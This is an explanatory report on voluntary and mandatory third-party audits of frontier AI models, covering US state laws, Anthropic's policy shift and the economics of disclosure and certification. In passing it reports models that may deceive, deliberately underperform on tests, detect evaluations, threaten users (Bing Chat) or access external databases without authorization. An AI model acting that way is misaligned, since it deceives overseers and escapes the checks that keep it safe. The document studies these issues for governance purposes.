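# Voluntary and mandatory third-party audits of foundation models: what the evidence shows

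## What a third-party audit of a foundation model is, and what makes it voluntary or mandatory

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that can be used for many tasks, from writing software to answering medical questions. The best known are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The most capable are called frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier as long as its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Few companies develop such models. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the American leaders, and adds that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also develop them.

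In a third-party audit of a foundation model, an outside body examines the developer's models, claims or practices against stated criteria and reports its judgement. A developer may claim, for example, that its model gives no useful help to someone building a biological weapon, or that thieves could not copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). So far developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to undergo an audit, but several governments are now considering whether to make audits mandatory.

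### Why outsiders cannot check most safety claims

Developers publish test results, often in a "system card" that accompanies a new model, and anyone can try the product, but outsiders can check only some of a company's claims this way. If a company states that its model refuses to help with dangerous pathogens, an outsider with a subscription can type in such requests and count the refusals. The outsider cannot find out how the model behaves with its safeguards switched off, how hard the company's own testers tried to get around them, or whether the company left an awkward result out of its published account. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its conclusions hold elsewhere, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

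They expect the gap to widen, for four reasons. Developers may use some dangerous systems only in-house, or give selected customers versions with fewer guardrails. Developers also withhold details that would help attackers, such as their analyses of how someone might misuse a model to make chemical or biological weapons. As systems grow more complex, a final answer reveals less about how the system reached it. And more capable models may deceive, or deliberately underperform on tests. The developer's own staff face this last problem too, so giving an auditor full access to the company does not solve it.

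Some of this secrecy is legitimate, so demanding more publication would not by itself close the gap. But a company that assesses itself in private has a conflict of interest, because the people judging whether a model is safe enough work for a firm that wants to release it. An audit gets around both problems by having someone without a stake in the release see the confidential material and publish a conclusion that others can rely on. Brundage and colleagues advocate this approach, and a number of them work for organizations that assess AI models, so they have some interest in the field's growth. Their account of what public information leaves out does not depend on that interest.

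### Audit, evaluation, red-teaming, certification and inspection

Policy debates often use these terms interchangeably. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" for all of them. A statute has to be more exact, because each activity produces a different kind of result.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A laboratory might put several hundred virology questions to a model and compare its score with that of trained virologists. The result is a measurement. It can supply evidence for an audit, but it leaves open whether the score is acceptable and whether the company did anything about it. (Brundage and colleagues use the word more widely, for measuring the properties of organizations too. They reserve "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power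 a training run used.)

In red-teaming, testers play the attacker. For example, biologists might spend a week trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making a weapon. Seven companies promised the White House internal and external red-teaming in 2023, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Red-teaming can prove that a model has a weakness, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it has none, because a better team or more time might have found one.

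An audit compares evidence of this kind with a claim or a standard. Suppose a company has promised to test every new model for hacking skills and to delay release if the score passes a threshold. An auditor could check when the tests for the last few releases took place, rerun some of them, read the records of the release decisions, interview the people who signed, and report whether the company kept its promise. Not all work by outsiders is an audit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes arrangements in which outside experts mainly add capacity or specialist skill to a developer's own testing, and notes that such work is less about judging safety claims.

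Certification gives the judgement a formal status. Under early drafts of a California bill, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies designated by the state's Attorney General would have certified AI models and withdrawn the certificate from any that fell short. If a certified model then injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Certification would therefore have raised the stakes of a mistaken judgement, which could have weakened an injured person's case as well as misinforming readers. The legislature removed this scheme before passing the bill.

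In a government inspection, public officials examine the model. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the US government signed agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their powerful models. These tests are voluntary because they depend on the companies' consent, even though a government conducts them. An audit by a private firm, meanwhile, can be compulsory.

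### The parts of an audit

Every audit has an object, criteria, a degree of access, an auditor and a report. A weakness in any of them can spoil the result.

An audit may examine a model, a company's controls, or compliance with a law. A model can pass every test while the company stores its weights carelessly or runs a riskier model in-house, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organization. A team can also follow a careful process and still produce a poor system. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) presents a prototype audit, built on interviews with the people responsible for a system, whose rubric rates the design and deployment process separately from the quality of the result.

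An auditor needs criteria to judge what it finds. Financial auditors have long-established accounting rules. For AI, the only generally recognized framework for managing risk is a voluntary one that the US standards institute NIST released in 2023, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for audit laws. In practice, an auditor may fall back on the developer's own frontier AI framework, a published document on how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Better criteria are hard to write. The Center for Democracy and Technology finds little agreement on which risks matter most, and calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct tests that reliably measure what their makers intend. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) reports that AI systems are also changing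 faster than the methods for evaluating them. Criteria can also be secret. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release, which would leave the public unable to tell what standard a model had met by passing.

Auditors' access can range from the public product alone to model internals, training records, governance documents and staff interviews. Auditors can protect secrets, for instance by letting only a few team members read sensitive files, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Brundage and colleagues write that developers currently grant non-public access through individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope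 and publication of the work.

Auditors need both expertise and independence, and both are hard to secure. The audited company commonly chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to observe a waiting period before moving between audit and industry jobs. The Transparency Coalition puts more trust in reputation, citing the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after it approved the books of Enron, an energy company that failed amid fraud. But Andersen approved those books despite having a great deal of reputation to lose, so the example also suggests that the risk to an auditor's reputation does not always prevent bad audits.

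An audit ends with a report. A board may receive the full text, and a regulator sometimes does, but the public usually gets only a summary or a redacted version. The report should indicate how far readers can trust it, and Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale for this, the AI Assurance Levels. It should also specify when readers should stop relying on it, because developers change their systems constantly and a finding that was correct at the time of the audit can mislead within weeks.

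### From private audits to an immediate mandate

An audit is voluntary if no law requires it, so the developer can refuse it or negotiate its scope, the auditor's access and the publication of results. It is mandatory if a statute or regulator requires it and refusal has legal consequences. Governments can choose among roughly four arrangements, ranging from voluntary to mandatory.

The loosest kind of audit is purely private: the developer picks the auditor, agrees the terms and decides what to release. This remains true when the developer has publicly promised an audit. On 29 September 2026 six companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord under which an independent external auditor or evaluator is to assess whether their safety controls work. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord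 creates no new regulatory requirement. President Trump called it "morally binding", as quoted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). In December the six agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company that misses the hiring deadline will face embarrassment and perhaps the president's annoyance, but it will not have broken any law.

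A state can also vouch for auditors without requiring developers to use them. California did this in September 2026 with SB 813, under which a state agency designates independent verification organizations (IVOs), private assessors with demonstrated expertise. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to engage one. Designation therefore addresses the quality of auditors but does not make unwilling developers undergo an audit.

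A phased mandate does cover that developer, but only after a delay. Illinois passed the first such state law for frontier developers in July 2026, and it requires annual audits from January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The delay gives companies time to prepare and auditors time to hire. Legislators can also use it to observe voluntary audits and amend the requirement before it takes effect.

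The strictest form is an immediate mandate, where the duty to be audited applies as soon as the law takes effect and a regulator can punish refusal. Regulators already enforce a duty on listed companies to have their accounts audited every year, though that duty developed over decades. No American state yet has an audit duty in effect for developers of foundation models.

A legally voluntary audit could still be hard for a developer to decline if it needs a government contract or insurance. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, and they expect insurers to value audits as well.

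An audit can be mandatory even if the law fixes only some of its parts. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from disclosure to independent verification. But much of what the auditor verifies is the developer's compliance with its own safety framework, as Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* explains, so the company writes many of the criteria. A developer with a vague framework may therefore pass more easily than one that made precise promises. New York City's 2021 law made audits of AI hiring tools compulsory, but the scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). A voluntary audit with deep access and a demanding public standard could reveal more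 than either. So when mandatory audits seem to outperform voluntary ones, or the reverse, the reason may be the compulsion itself or the access, criteria or pay that came with it.

### Two questions, and the evidence that bears on them

A legislator choosing among these arrangements needs to know whether voluntary audits produce good enough evidence to base laws on, and what the public loses while the audits produce it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem an evidence dilemma, because acting early may entrench ineffective rules while waiting may leave serious risks in place.

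There are several kinds of evidence. Economists can use theory to work out which companies would volunteer for an audit and when a regulator gains by waiting, provided the theory's assumptions hold. In controlled experiments, researchers change one feature of an audit, such as who pays the auditor, and measure the effect. Other industries have had both voluntary and compulsory audits, so researchers can compare the two as a natural experiment, though in a setting unlike AI. Case reports from voluntary audits of AI models are the most directly relevant, but the developers that agree to an audit may differ from those that do not. Surveys and counts show how common outside assessment is and what experts want from it. Compulsory audits of digital services show what companies and auditors do when the law requires an audit. There will be no direct evidence from Illinois until its first compulsory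 audits in 2028.

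## The arguments over whether to gather evidence before requiring audits

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of frontier models assess and limit each model's risks before releasing it, subject to third-party auditing. He vetoed it even though he agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before protecting the public. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presents his veto as a response to the "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report on AI safety by 96 experts. The experts, whom *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) quotes at length, warned that if AI capabilities leapt ahead while governments waited, some risks might become impossible to reduce.

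Legislators considering mandatory audits may not know whether frontier models are dangerous enough to justify the requirement, or whether auditors can detect the danger. Evidence on one question does not settle the other. For example, it might be clear that a model can break into computer networks even though nobody has a reliable way to audit the company that built it. Much of the debate is confused because one side asks for proof that audits work and the other responds with proof that the models are dangerous.

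### The case for learning first

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, made the fullest case for learning before requiring audits, though it has since changed its position. In its 2023 *AI Accountability Policy Comment*, it advised a US agency that the government should require outside red-teaming before advanced AI systems are released. But it wanted good outside red-teaming to be available before the requirement took effect, because nearly all the people with the skills worked inside private AI laboratories. Anthropic also showed how slowly researchers build tests, citing a benchmark for social bias that took seven doctoral students and a professor six months to build. Each developer then still had to write its own software to run it.

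A year later Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) extended this reasoning from red-teaming to outside testing in general. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The law will eventually require some form of third-party testing before a developer can release a model widely.
2. Nobody yet knows which tests and standards would be appropriate or effective.
3. The way to find out is to build a prototype of the testing regime and generate evidence about it.
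4. Regulations are hard to remove once passed, so a mistake in the first law will last.
5. Companies should therefore go through practice runs, sometimes with outside oversight, and the law should then require a small set of tests where companies have poor incentives to govern themselves.

Anthropic worried that a test might be easy to run but measure safety too badly to achieve anything, or be accurate but so laborious that it would favour companies with the money to comply.

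The second premise was true in 2024, and much of it still is. The fourth is plausible, but voluntary practice can also be hard to undo. If developers spend several years choosing and paying their own auditors, a legislature that later wants a different arrangement will face auditing firms that stand to lose income. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate the general point with the internet, whose early technical choices persisted even after their risks became apparent.

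The argument depends mostly on the third premise. An auditor can learn from a practice run whether a test is feasible in two weeks, or how to handle secret files safely, but can learn much less about what a reluctant company would hide, because the company can refuse or limit the run. The case for learning first therefore depends on how well the lessons of voluntary audits apply to developers that don't want to be audited. It also depends on the practice period ending, and the 2024 essay doesn't specify a date or a finding that would end it.

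### Are there enough competent auditors?

Some opponents of compulsory audits say that nobody is yet qualified to carry them out. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations made this argument in a letter opposing AB 1405, a California bill to set up a register of AI auditors. According to the Assembly committee's July 2026 analysis of SB 813, which reproduces part of the letter, they called AI auditing "virtually non-existent", with no comprehensive standards, no rules for auditors' professional conduct and too few resources for complex audits. They argued that auditors need recognized credentials, a duty of confidentiality, and some exposure to legal and reputational consequences for bad work, as well as independence. Without these, a compulsory audit would give official standing to a report that nobody has reason to trust.

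The committee's staff read the same letter as a reason to act. They reasoned that if the obstacle is the lack of a framework for auditors, the state can supply one, and SB 813 would create a commission to write the standards. The Chamber and TechNet, one of the trade associations, objected to that too. The Chamber doubted that seven commissioners could have the expertise to set standards for fields as different as health care and transport, and preferred established standards bodies, which convene thousands of experts over many years. TechNet warned of conflicting state rules. Either objection may be sound, but many years is a long time in AI, and neither group explained how the missing auditing profession would develop sooner.

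The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's market for AI assurance, which includes audits and other ways of checking whether an AI system is trustworthy. They employ about 12,500 people and added roughly £1 billion to the economy in 2024, so AI auditing is not "virtually non-existent". But the count covers AI systems of every kind, not just foundation models, and independent third-party firms make up a fairly small part of it. The government also could not tell how good the work was. None of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance came from an organization accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

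The government considered three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering individual auditors, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting whole firms. It chose to begin with individuals. Its reasons are more specific than the general complaint that the field is young:

- Certifying a process requires an agreed standard for that process. Many standards for AI are new and few firms have adopted them, so a certificate could suggest a consensus that does not exist.
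- A certificate is also slow to change, while good practice in AI assurance is still developing. In cybersecurity, certification under one international scheme takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have decided it costs too much.
- Accrediting firms requires general criteria for competence, which are hard to write when the firms offer such different services.

The government thought it was too early to set up even a regulated professional body for individual auditors. Instead, it began with a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills auditors need and identify the information they need from clients. It also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods.

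UKAS was already accrediting bodies to issue certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization. The government thought this kind of accreditation was the most feasible in the near term. This is consistent with the reasoning above, because the certificate only shows that a company has an orderly system for managing AI, and a company with such a system could still release a dangerous model.

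The roadmap neither proposes nor rejects compulsory audits, but its findings bear on whether a competent profession will grow without a mandate. Some evidence suggests it could, since the market has reached its present size while most audits remain optional. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reports that investors now ask for assurance evidence and that insurers consider it in their decisions, though techUK is a trade association for technology firms and has an interest in an active market. But the UK government found that investors had little incentive to fund new assurance methods, and that auditors often could not get the information they needed because clients feared for their commercial secrets. A legal right of access might solve that last problem, which better training would not. The shortage of auditors is therefore a good reason to allow some time before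 a mandate takes effect, as Illinois has done, but a weaker reason to have no mandate at all.

### The case that waiting keeps the evidence out of reach

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a government that insists on evidence before it regulates will have trouble getting any. The paper accepts evidence as a basis for policy but objects to a standard of proof so high that it blocks the rules that would produce the evidence.

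They start by claiming that the existing record is biased, and that much of the bias understates risk. Companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of the technical and managerial decisions behind it. Some harms are also hard to study in a laboratory, and some come without warning, as when the space shuttle Challenger exploded after nine successful missions. Technology companies also employ or fund many AI researchers. A legislature that waits for this record to become alarming may therefore act too late.

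Casper and colleagues base their remedy on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason not to postpone a process rule, since the purpose of a process rule is to reduce that ignorance. One of their fifteen proposed process rules would require an independent assessor to examine a frontier system's risks and report its own access, methods and findings. In February 2025 they found partial versions of this requirement in China, the European Union and South Korea, and none in Brazil, Canada, Britain or the United States.

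Casper and colleagues also describe what they call the "Deny and Delay Playbook", in which tobacco companies in the 1960s, and later opponents of climate policy, asked for more research to delay regulation. They set quotations from those campaigns beside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047, and invite the reader to guess which is which. They also note that a 2024 essay calling for a high evidentiary standard did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had company ties. This is a good reason to ask who gains from a delay, but a person with a financial interest in waiting can still be right that a particular rule is premature. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as part of one camp.

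Casper and colleagues' argument is weakest where it claims that process rules do little harm. Their example is a requirement to register large models, where a badly drawn threshold would merely give some companies unnecessary paperwork. An audit costs more than registration and can do damage of its own. A lenient auditor may reassure the public about an unsafe model, and a careless one may leak details that help someone steal it. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised to do much of what the rules would require. That answers the complaint about burden, but it also suggests that a mandate would add less new information than they hope. The benefit would then mostly be that companies could not quietly drop these practices when competition intensifies, which is how Anthropic defended California's disclosure law, SB 53.

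Critics also worry that process rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information those rules produced proved persuasive, and that a democracy should not need protection from information about the products it uses.

For audits, the argument depends on whether a mandate brings out facts that developers would otherwise withhold. New York City's narrow law on hiring tools suggests that it may not. A mandate produces evidence only if it gives auditors access and requires the results to be published. The argument also does not extend to schemes in which a bad audit blocks a model's release, because that would be a substantive rule, and Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason against substantive rules.

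### What changed Anthropic's view

Anthropic moved towards compulsory audits in stages. In late 2024, its essay *The case for targeted regulation* described the company's Responsible Scaling Policy as a prototype for regulation. The policy requires Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards as its models reach set levels of capability. The essay conceded that the public could not check whether any company was following such a policy, and asked for "some mechanism" of verification. It also called on governments to act within eighteen months. In 2025, Anthropic backed SB 53, which requires disclosure but no audit.

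The eighteen months ran out in spring 2026. That June, an essay by the company's chief executive, Amodei, went much further. *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that frontier models should have to pass testing and auditing, as aircraft do. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release based on the results.

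Amodei writes that he did not ask for this earlier because, in 2023 and 2024, he expected serious risks but could not tell what form they would take. A law written then would probably have addressed the wrong ones. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own policy, he writes that when a company commits to a fixed list of safety requirements, 95% of the compliance effort can easily go to items that hardly matter, while some of the largest risks are not on the list. A company can revise its own policy much more easily than a legislature can revise a statute. The plan was therefore to require disclosure first and use what it revealed to write a precise law later.

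By June 2026 he judged that the risks were "clearly here". His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how seriously frontier models could threaten computer security, including at banks and in critical infrastructure. He expected biological risks to follow soon and thought politicians had become more willing to act.

All of this is evidence that the models are dangerous, whereas the 2024 essay had proposed gathering evidence on which tests and standards work. Amodei cites no trial showing that third-party audits catch dangerous models. In the framework issued with his essay, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist, but would still require developers to engage one within six months of the law's enactment. Anthropic came to think that waiting had become too risky, but it did not find that the auditors were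 ready. The position is coherent, since a flawed audit this year can be more useful than a good one in three years if the danger is growing fast (economic theory offers a way to calculate when waiting is worthwhile). But the company's change of mind is not evidence that the trial period succeeded.

The framework makes some allowance for the evaluators' inexperience. It specifies their access (an unredacted risk report, the most capable models, answers to reasonable questions) and would let them publish criticism, but it largely doesn't prescribe their methods. To stop developers from picking the most lenient evaluator, it suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the better ones at random, with money from a common fund. It also allows lawmakers to start with lighter enforcement and tighten it as the field matures.

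Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Anthropic's proposal would spare small firms, because it covers only developers that exceed a compute threshold and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Complying might still cost Anthropic less than it would cost its large rivals, because the company already gives a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, what it calls "employee-like access". But the proposal would also let the government stop Anthropic's own releases, which seems odd if its motives are purely commercial. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported a split between Anthropic and some other large companies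 over a Massachusetts bill that would require independent evaluation every four months.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for his history of the US Food and Drug Administration, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison with aircraft and drugs in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Under drug-style approval, a company must run prescribed experiments, and the government grants or refuses a licence partly on the results. This works best when the product is well defined, experiments can show how likely it is to cause harm, the harm stays with the people who use it, and one company is responsible. Carpenter and Ezell find that frontier AI fits poorly on each count. The product is hard to define, the possible harms are too uncertain for reliable probabilities, the risks may spread beyond users, and many parties help build and deploy a system. They suggest that experience with other forms of AI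 regulation and better tests could overcome some of these difficulties.

Their doubts apply most strongly to the power to block a release, which makes sense only if tests beforehand predict how a model will behave afterwards. One reason for caution, which Bommasani and colleagues mention, is that models can often detect when they are being evaluated. An audit that ends in a published report depends less on such predictions, since an auditor can determine, without forecasting the model's behaviour, whether a company ran its tests and followed its own rules.

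### Trust but verify

After his veto, Newsom asked three scholars to lead a report on how California should govern frontier AI. The group published it in June 2025 and called its approach "trust but verify". The group argued that developers know more about their models than any government does, so the state should draw on their expertise and let them design much of their own safety practice. It also argued that the state should require developers to disclose that practice and ensure that outsiders can check their claims.

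Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers can draw evidence from simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries, as well as from harm that has already occurred. They note that people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode. One of their cases is the energy industry, where companies had studied the climate effects of fossil fuels but did not fully share what they knew. Independent assessment could have given governments that evidence sooner. Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute the same motives to AI companies, but they report that major developers disclosed little about risk mitigation, with an average openness score of 31% in a 2024 index. They also show that evidence can change within months. Between their draft in March 2025 and the final version in June, evidence had grown that models could help novices to make chemical,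 biological or nuclear weapons.

The report is less definite about whether audits should be compulsory, and it endorses no particular bill. Inside Global Tech's law-firm summary, *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), notes that the report calls third-party risk assessments "essential", but one of the report's main proposals on the subject is legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. Such protection helps people who want to examine a model, but does not require the developer to give them access to anything beyond the public product.

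SB 53 then turned the approach into law, with a gap on the side of verification. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The final law contains no such duty. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who studied its implementation in November 2026, describe the law as a way to ease the evidence dilemma: companies disclose their practices and the reasons behind them, and government bodies check the claims. In the year after it passed, they write, risks that had been hypothetical became documented. Models exploited software flaws that nobody had known about and got into external databases without authorization. They conclude that California needs stronger capacity for evaluation and assessment, and that SB 53 should not be the last word. (Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the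 2025 report and co-wrote the 2026 one, has since joined Anthropic, and one of the 2026 report's advisers has joined OpenAI. A reader may want to bear that in mind when weighing advice to trust developers.)

The middle position combines Casper and colleagues' view that a law can generate evidence with the view in Anthropic's 2024 essay that detailed standards should wait. It assumes that legislators will act on the evidence once they have it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank survey of frontier AI legislation up to June 2026, gives some reason to doubt this. It found that modest state bills that mirror industry practice became law while the strictest ones failed. If that pattern holds, a law passed after a period of voluntary audits will tend to require whatever companies were already doing, even where the audits showed that it was not enough.

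Illinois is a partial counterexample. Its legislature copied most of California's disclosure law, SB 53, and added the annual audit that California had dropped. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. But the legislature acted less than a year after SB 53 passed, before anyone could have learned much from disclosures under that law about how to audit a developer. To base its decision on evidence, a legislature could state in advance which findings would trigger an audit requirement, much as Anthropic's scaling policy ties stronger safeguards to specific capabilities. People could agree to such a rule even if they disagree about how soon those findings will appear.

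## Theory: who volunteers for an audit, and when waiting to regulate pays

A rule like that works only if voluntary audits produce the findings that would trigger it, and this depends on which developers volunteer. Economists have spent decades studying the closely related question of when a seller who knows a product's quality will reveal it to buyers. Their classic answer is "nearly always". If that were true of AI, a mandate would add little, because customers would assume the worst of any company that refused an audit.

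### Why silence should look bad

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100, and buyers cannot see inside. The seller knows the number and can withhold it, but cannot lie about it. Buyers reason that a seller with three apples would label the box "at least three" to get a higher price, so they assume an unlabeled box is empty. By the same logic, they take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number, even without competitors or hope of repeat business.

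Suppose that five AI developers would score 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 in a safety audit. Each knows its own score and earns $1 million for every point that customers believe it would get.

1. If nobody publishes a score, customers assume the average, 50. The developers with 70 and 90 gain by publishing.
2. The three silent developers now average 30, so the one with 50 publishes.
3. The last two average 20, so the one with 30 publishes.
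4. Only the developer with 10 stays silent, and customers can work out why.

Economists call this process unravelling. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a version of it for a "persuasion game", in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which facts to show a buyer or a regulator. The buyer or regulator assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the interested party does best to disclose everything relevant.

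### Where the argument fails for AI developers

The result needs several assumptions, and most of them are doubtful for AI developers:

- Disclosure costs almost nothing. An audit of a frontier developer takes scarce experts and exposes trade secrets. If it cost each of the five developers $25 million, those with 70 and 90 would still publish. The one with 50 would gain only $20 million by separating itself from the two worst, so it would stay silent with them.
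- The company has the evidence, and everyone knows it. A company that has never commissioned an audit has no result to hide. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) traces this objection to work by Dye in 1985. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that unravelling fails when outsiders do not know how much evidence a company holds and the company cannot prove that it has none. A developer that expects a bad result therefore has a reason not to look.
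- Outsiders can check the claim. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. "We ran this test before release" resembles the diamond's weight, but "our model is safe" is closer to the boast.
- Outsiders notice when something is missing. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know." He also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few results, and finds that the seller then reports the most favourable ones. A developer that runs 200 tests could do the same with the ten it publishes.
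- The people who reward disclosure are the ones who bear the risk. Grossman's buyers want to know about the apples because they are paying for them. The victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have bought the model, and its customers may not pay extra to protect them.

The assumption that companies do not lie outright holds up better, since a false statement to investors or customers can lead to a lawsuit.

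Unravelling can also fail when the audience has few possible responses. Suppose a government department can only buy a model or reject it, and buys any model it expects to score at least 55. Four developers have models that score 30, 50, 70 and 90, and each says only that its model scores "at least 30". The department expects the average, 60, so it would buy from any of them. The two best developers would make the sale anyway, so they have no reason to say more. The other two sell models that the department would have rejected if it had seen their scores. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) shows that voluntary disclosure can leave an audience much worse off than compulsory disclosure would. That analysis concentrates on the outcomes that are best for the informed party, here the developers, and a department that treated "at least 30" as exactly 30 would do better.

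*False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2005) shows why even a good company may not announce good news when its audience has some information of its own. The companies with the most to gain from an announcement are those that only just earned the good news, so announcing it can make a company look mediocre. The paper tests the idea on academics by checking who uses "Dr" or "Professor" in a voicemail greeting. A developer with an excellent reputation might therefore skip an audit that its weaker rivals advertise. A mandate would help that developer, because nobody could take a compulsory audit as a sign that it was eager to prove itself.

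Grossman suggests that a seller who cannot prove quality can instead guarantee the buyer against a visible failure. A carmaker can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and this promise costs more if its cars are bad. An AI developer could similarly accept liability for harm, but the promise is worth only as much as the company can pay, which would not cover a catastrophe.

### Certifiers that reveal little and clients that shop around

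The discussion so far assumes that auditors report truthfully, but auditors have their own interests. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) finds that, in a class of settings, a certifier with no competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard.

To see why, suppose the certifier gives the same certificate to each of the five developers that scores at least 10. Customers then value a certified developer at the average, $50 million, and assume that an uncertified one is the worst, worth $10 million. Each developer will pay up to $40 million for the certificate, so the certifier collects $200 million, and customers learn nothing because all five are certified. If the certifier instead published exact scores and charged everyone the same fee, the weaker developers would not pay, and it could collect at most $90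 million, from the best three.

US appliance labels show a mild version of this contrast. As *Coarse Grades* describes, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use and expected running cost. The compulsory label is more informative because regulators specified what it must contain, so a vaguely worded audit law would not have the same effect.

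A vague certificate may still be better than none. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) find that when a seller chooses how good to make a product, a certifier gives the seller a reason to improve it, though quality remains lower than if buyers were fully informed.

Lizzeri finds that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, while Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, find that it can make matters worse. The results differ mostly because Lizzeri's certifiers commit in advance to a policy on what they will reveal, whereas in the credit-ratings model the issuer of an investment sees the proposed rating first and pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors in that model also take ratings at face value.

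This arrangement creates two problems. A rating agency will inflate its rating whenever the fee exceeds the reputational damage it expects if the investment fails. An issuer that dislikes an honest rating can also hide it and try another agency. Suppose each auditor has a 20% chance of mistakenly passing an unsafe AI model, and the auditors' mistakes are independent. A developer that can hide failures then has a 20% chance of getting a pass for that model if it tries one auditor, 36% if it tries two and 67% if it tries five, even though every auditor is honest. Bolton and colleagues find that, because issuers can shop around in this way, two honest agencies serve the market less well than one honest agency, though still better than a single agency that inflates its ratings.

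Readers could discount a lone favourable report if they knew how many auditors the company had approached. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* examines what happens when they do not know. Outsiders may not know this about AI audits, because developers currently negotiate them under private contracts. There are too few qualified auditors today for developers to shop around much for a favourable report. Opponents of a mandate want the number of auditors to grow first, but that growth would make shopping easier.

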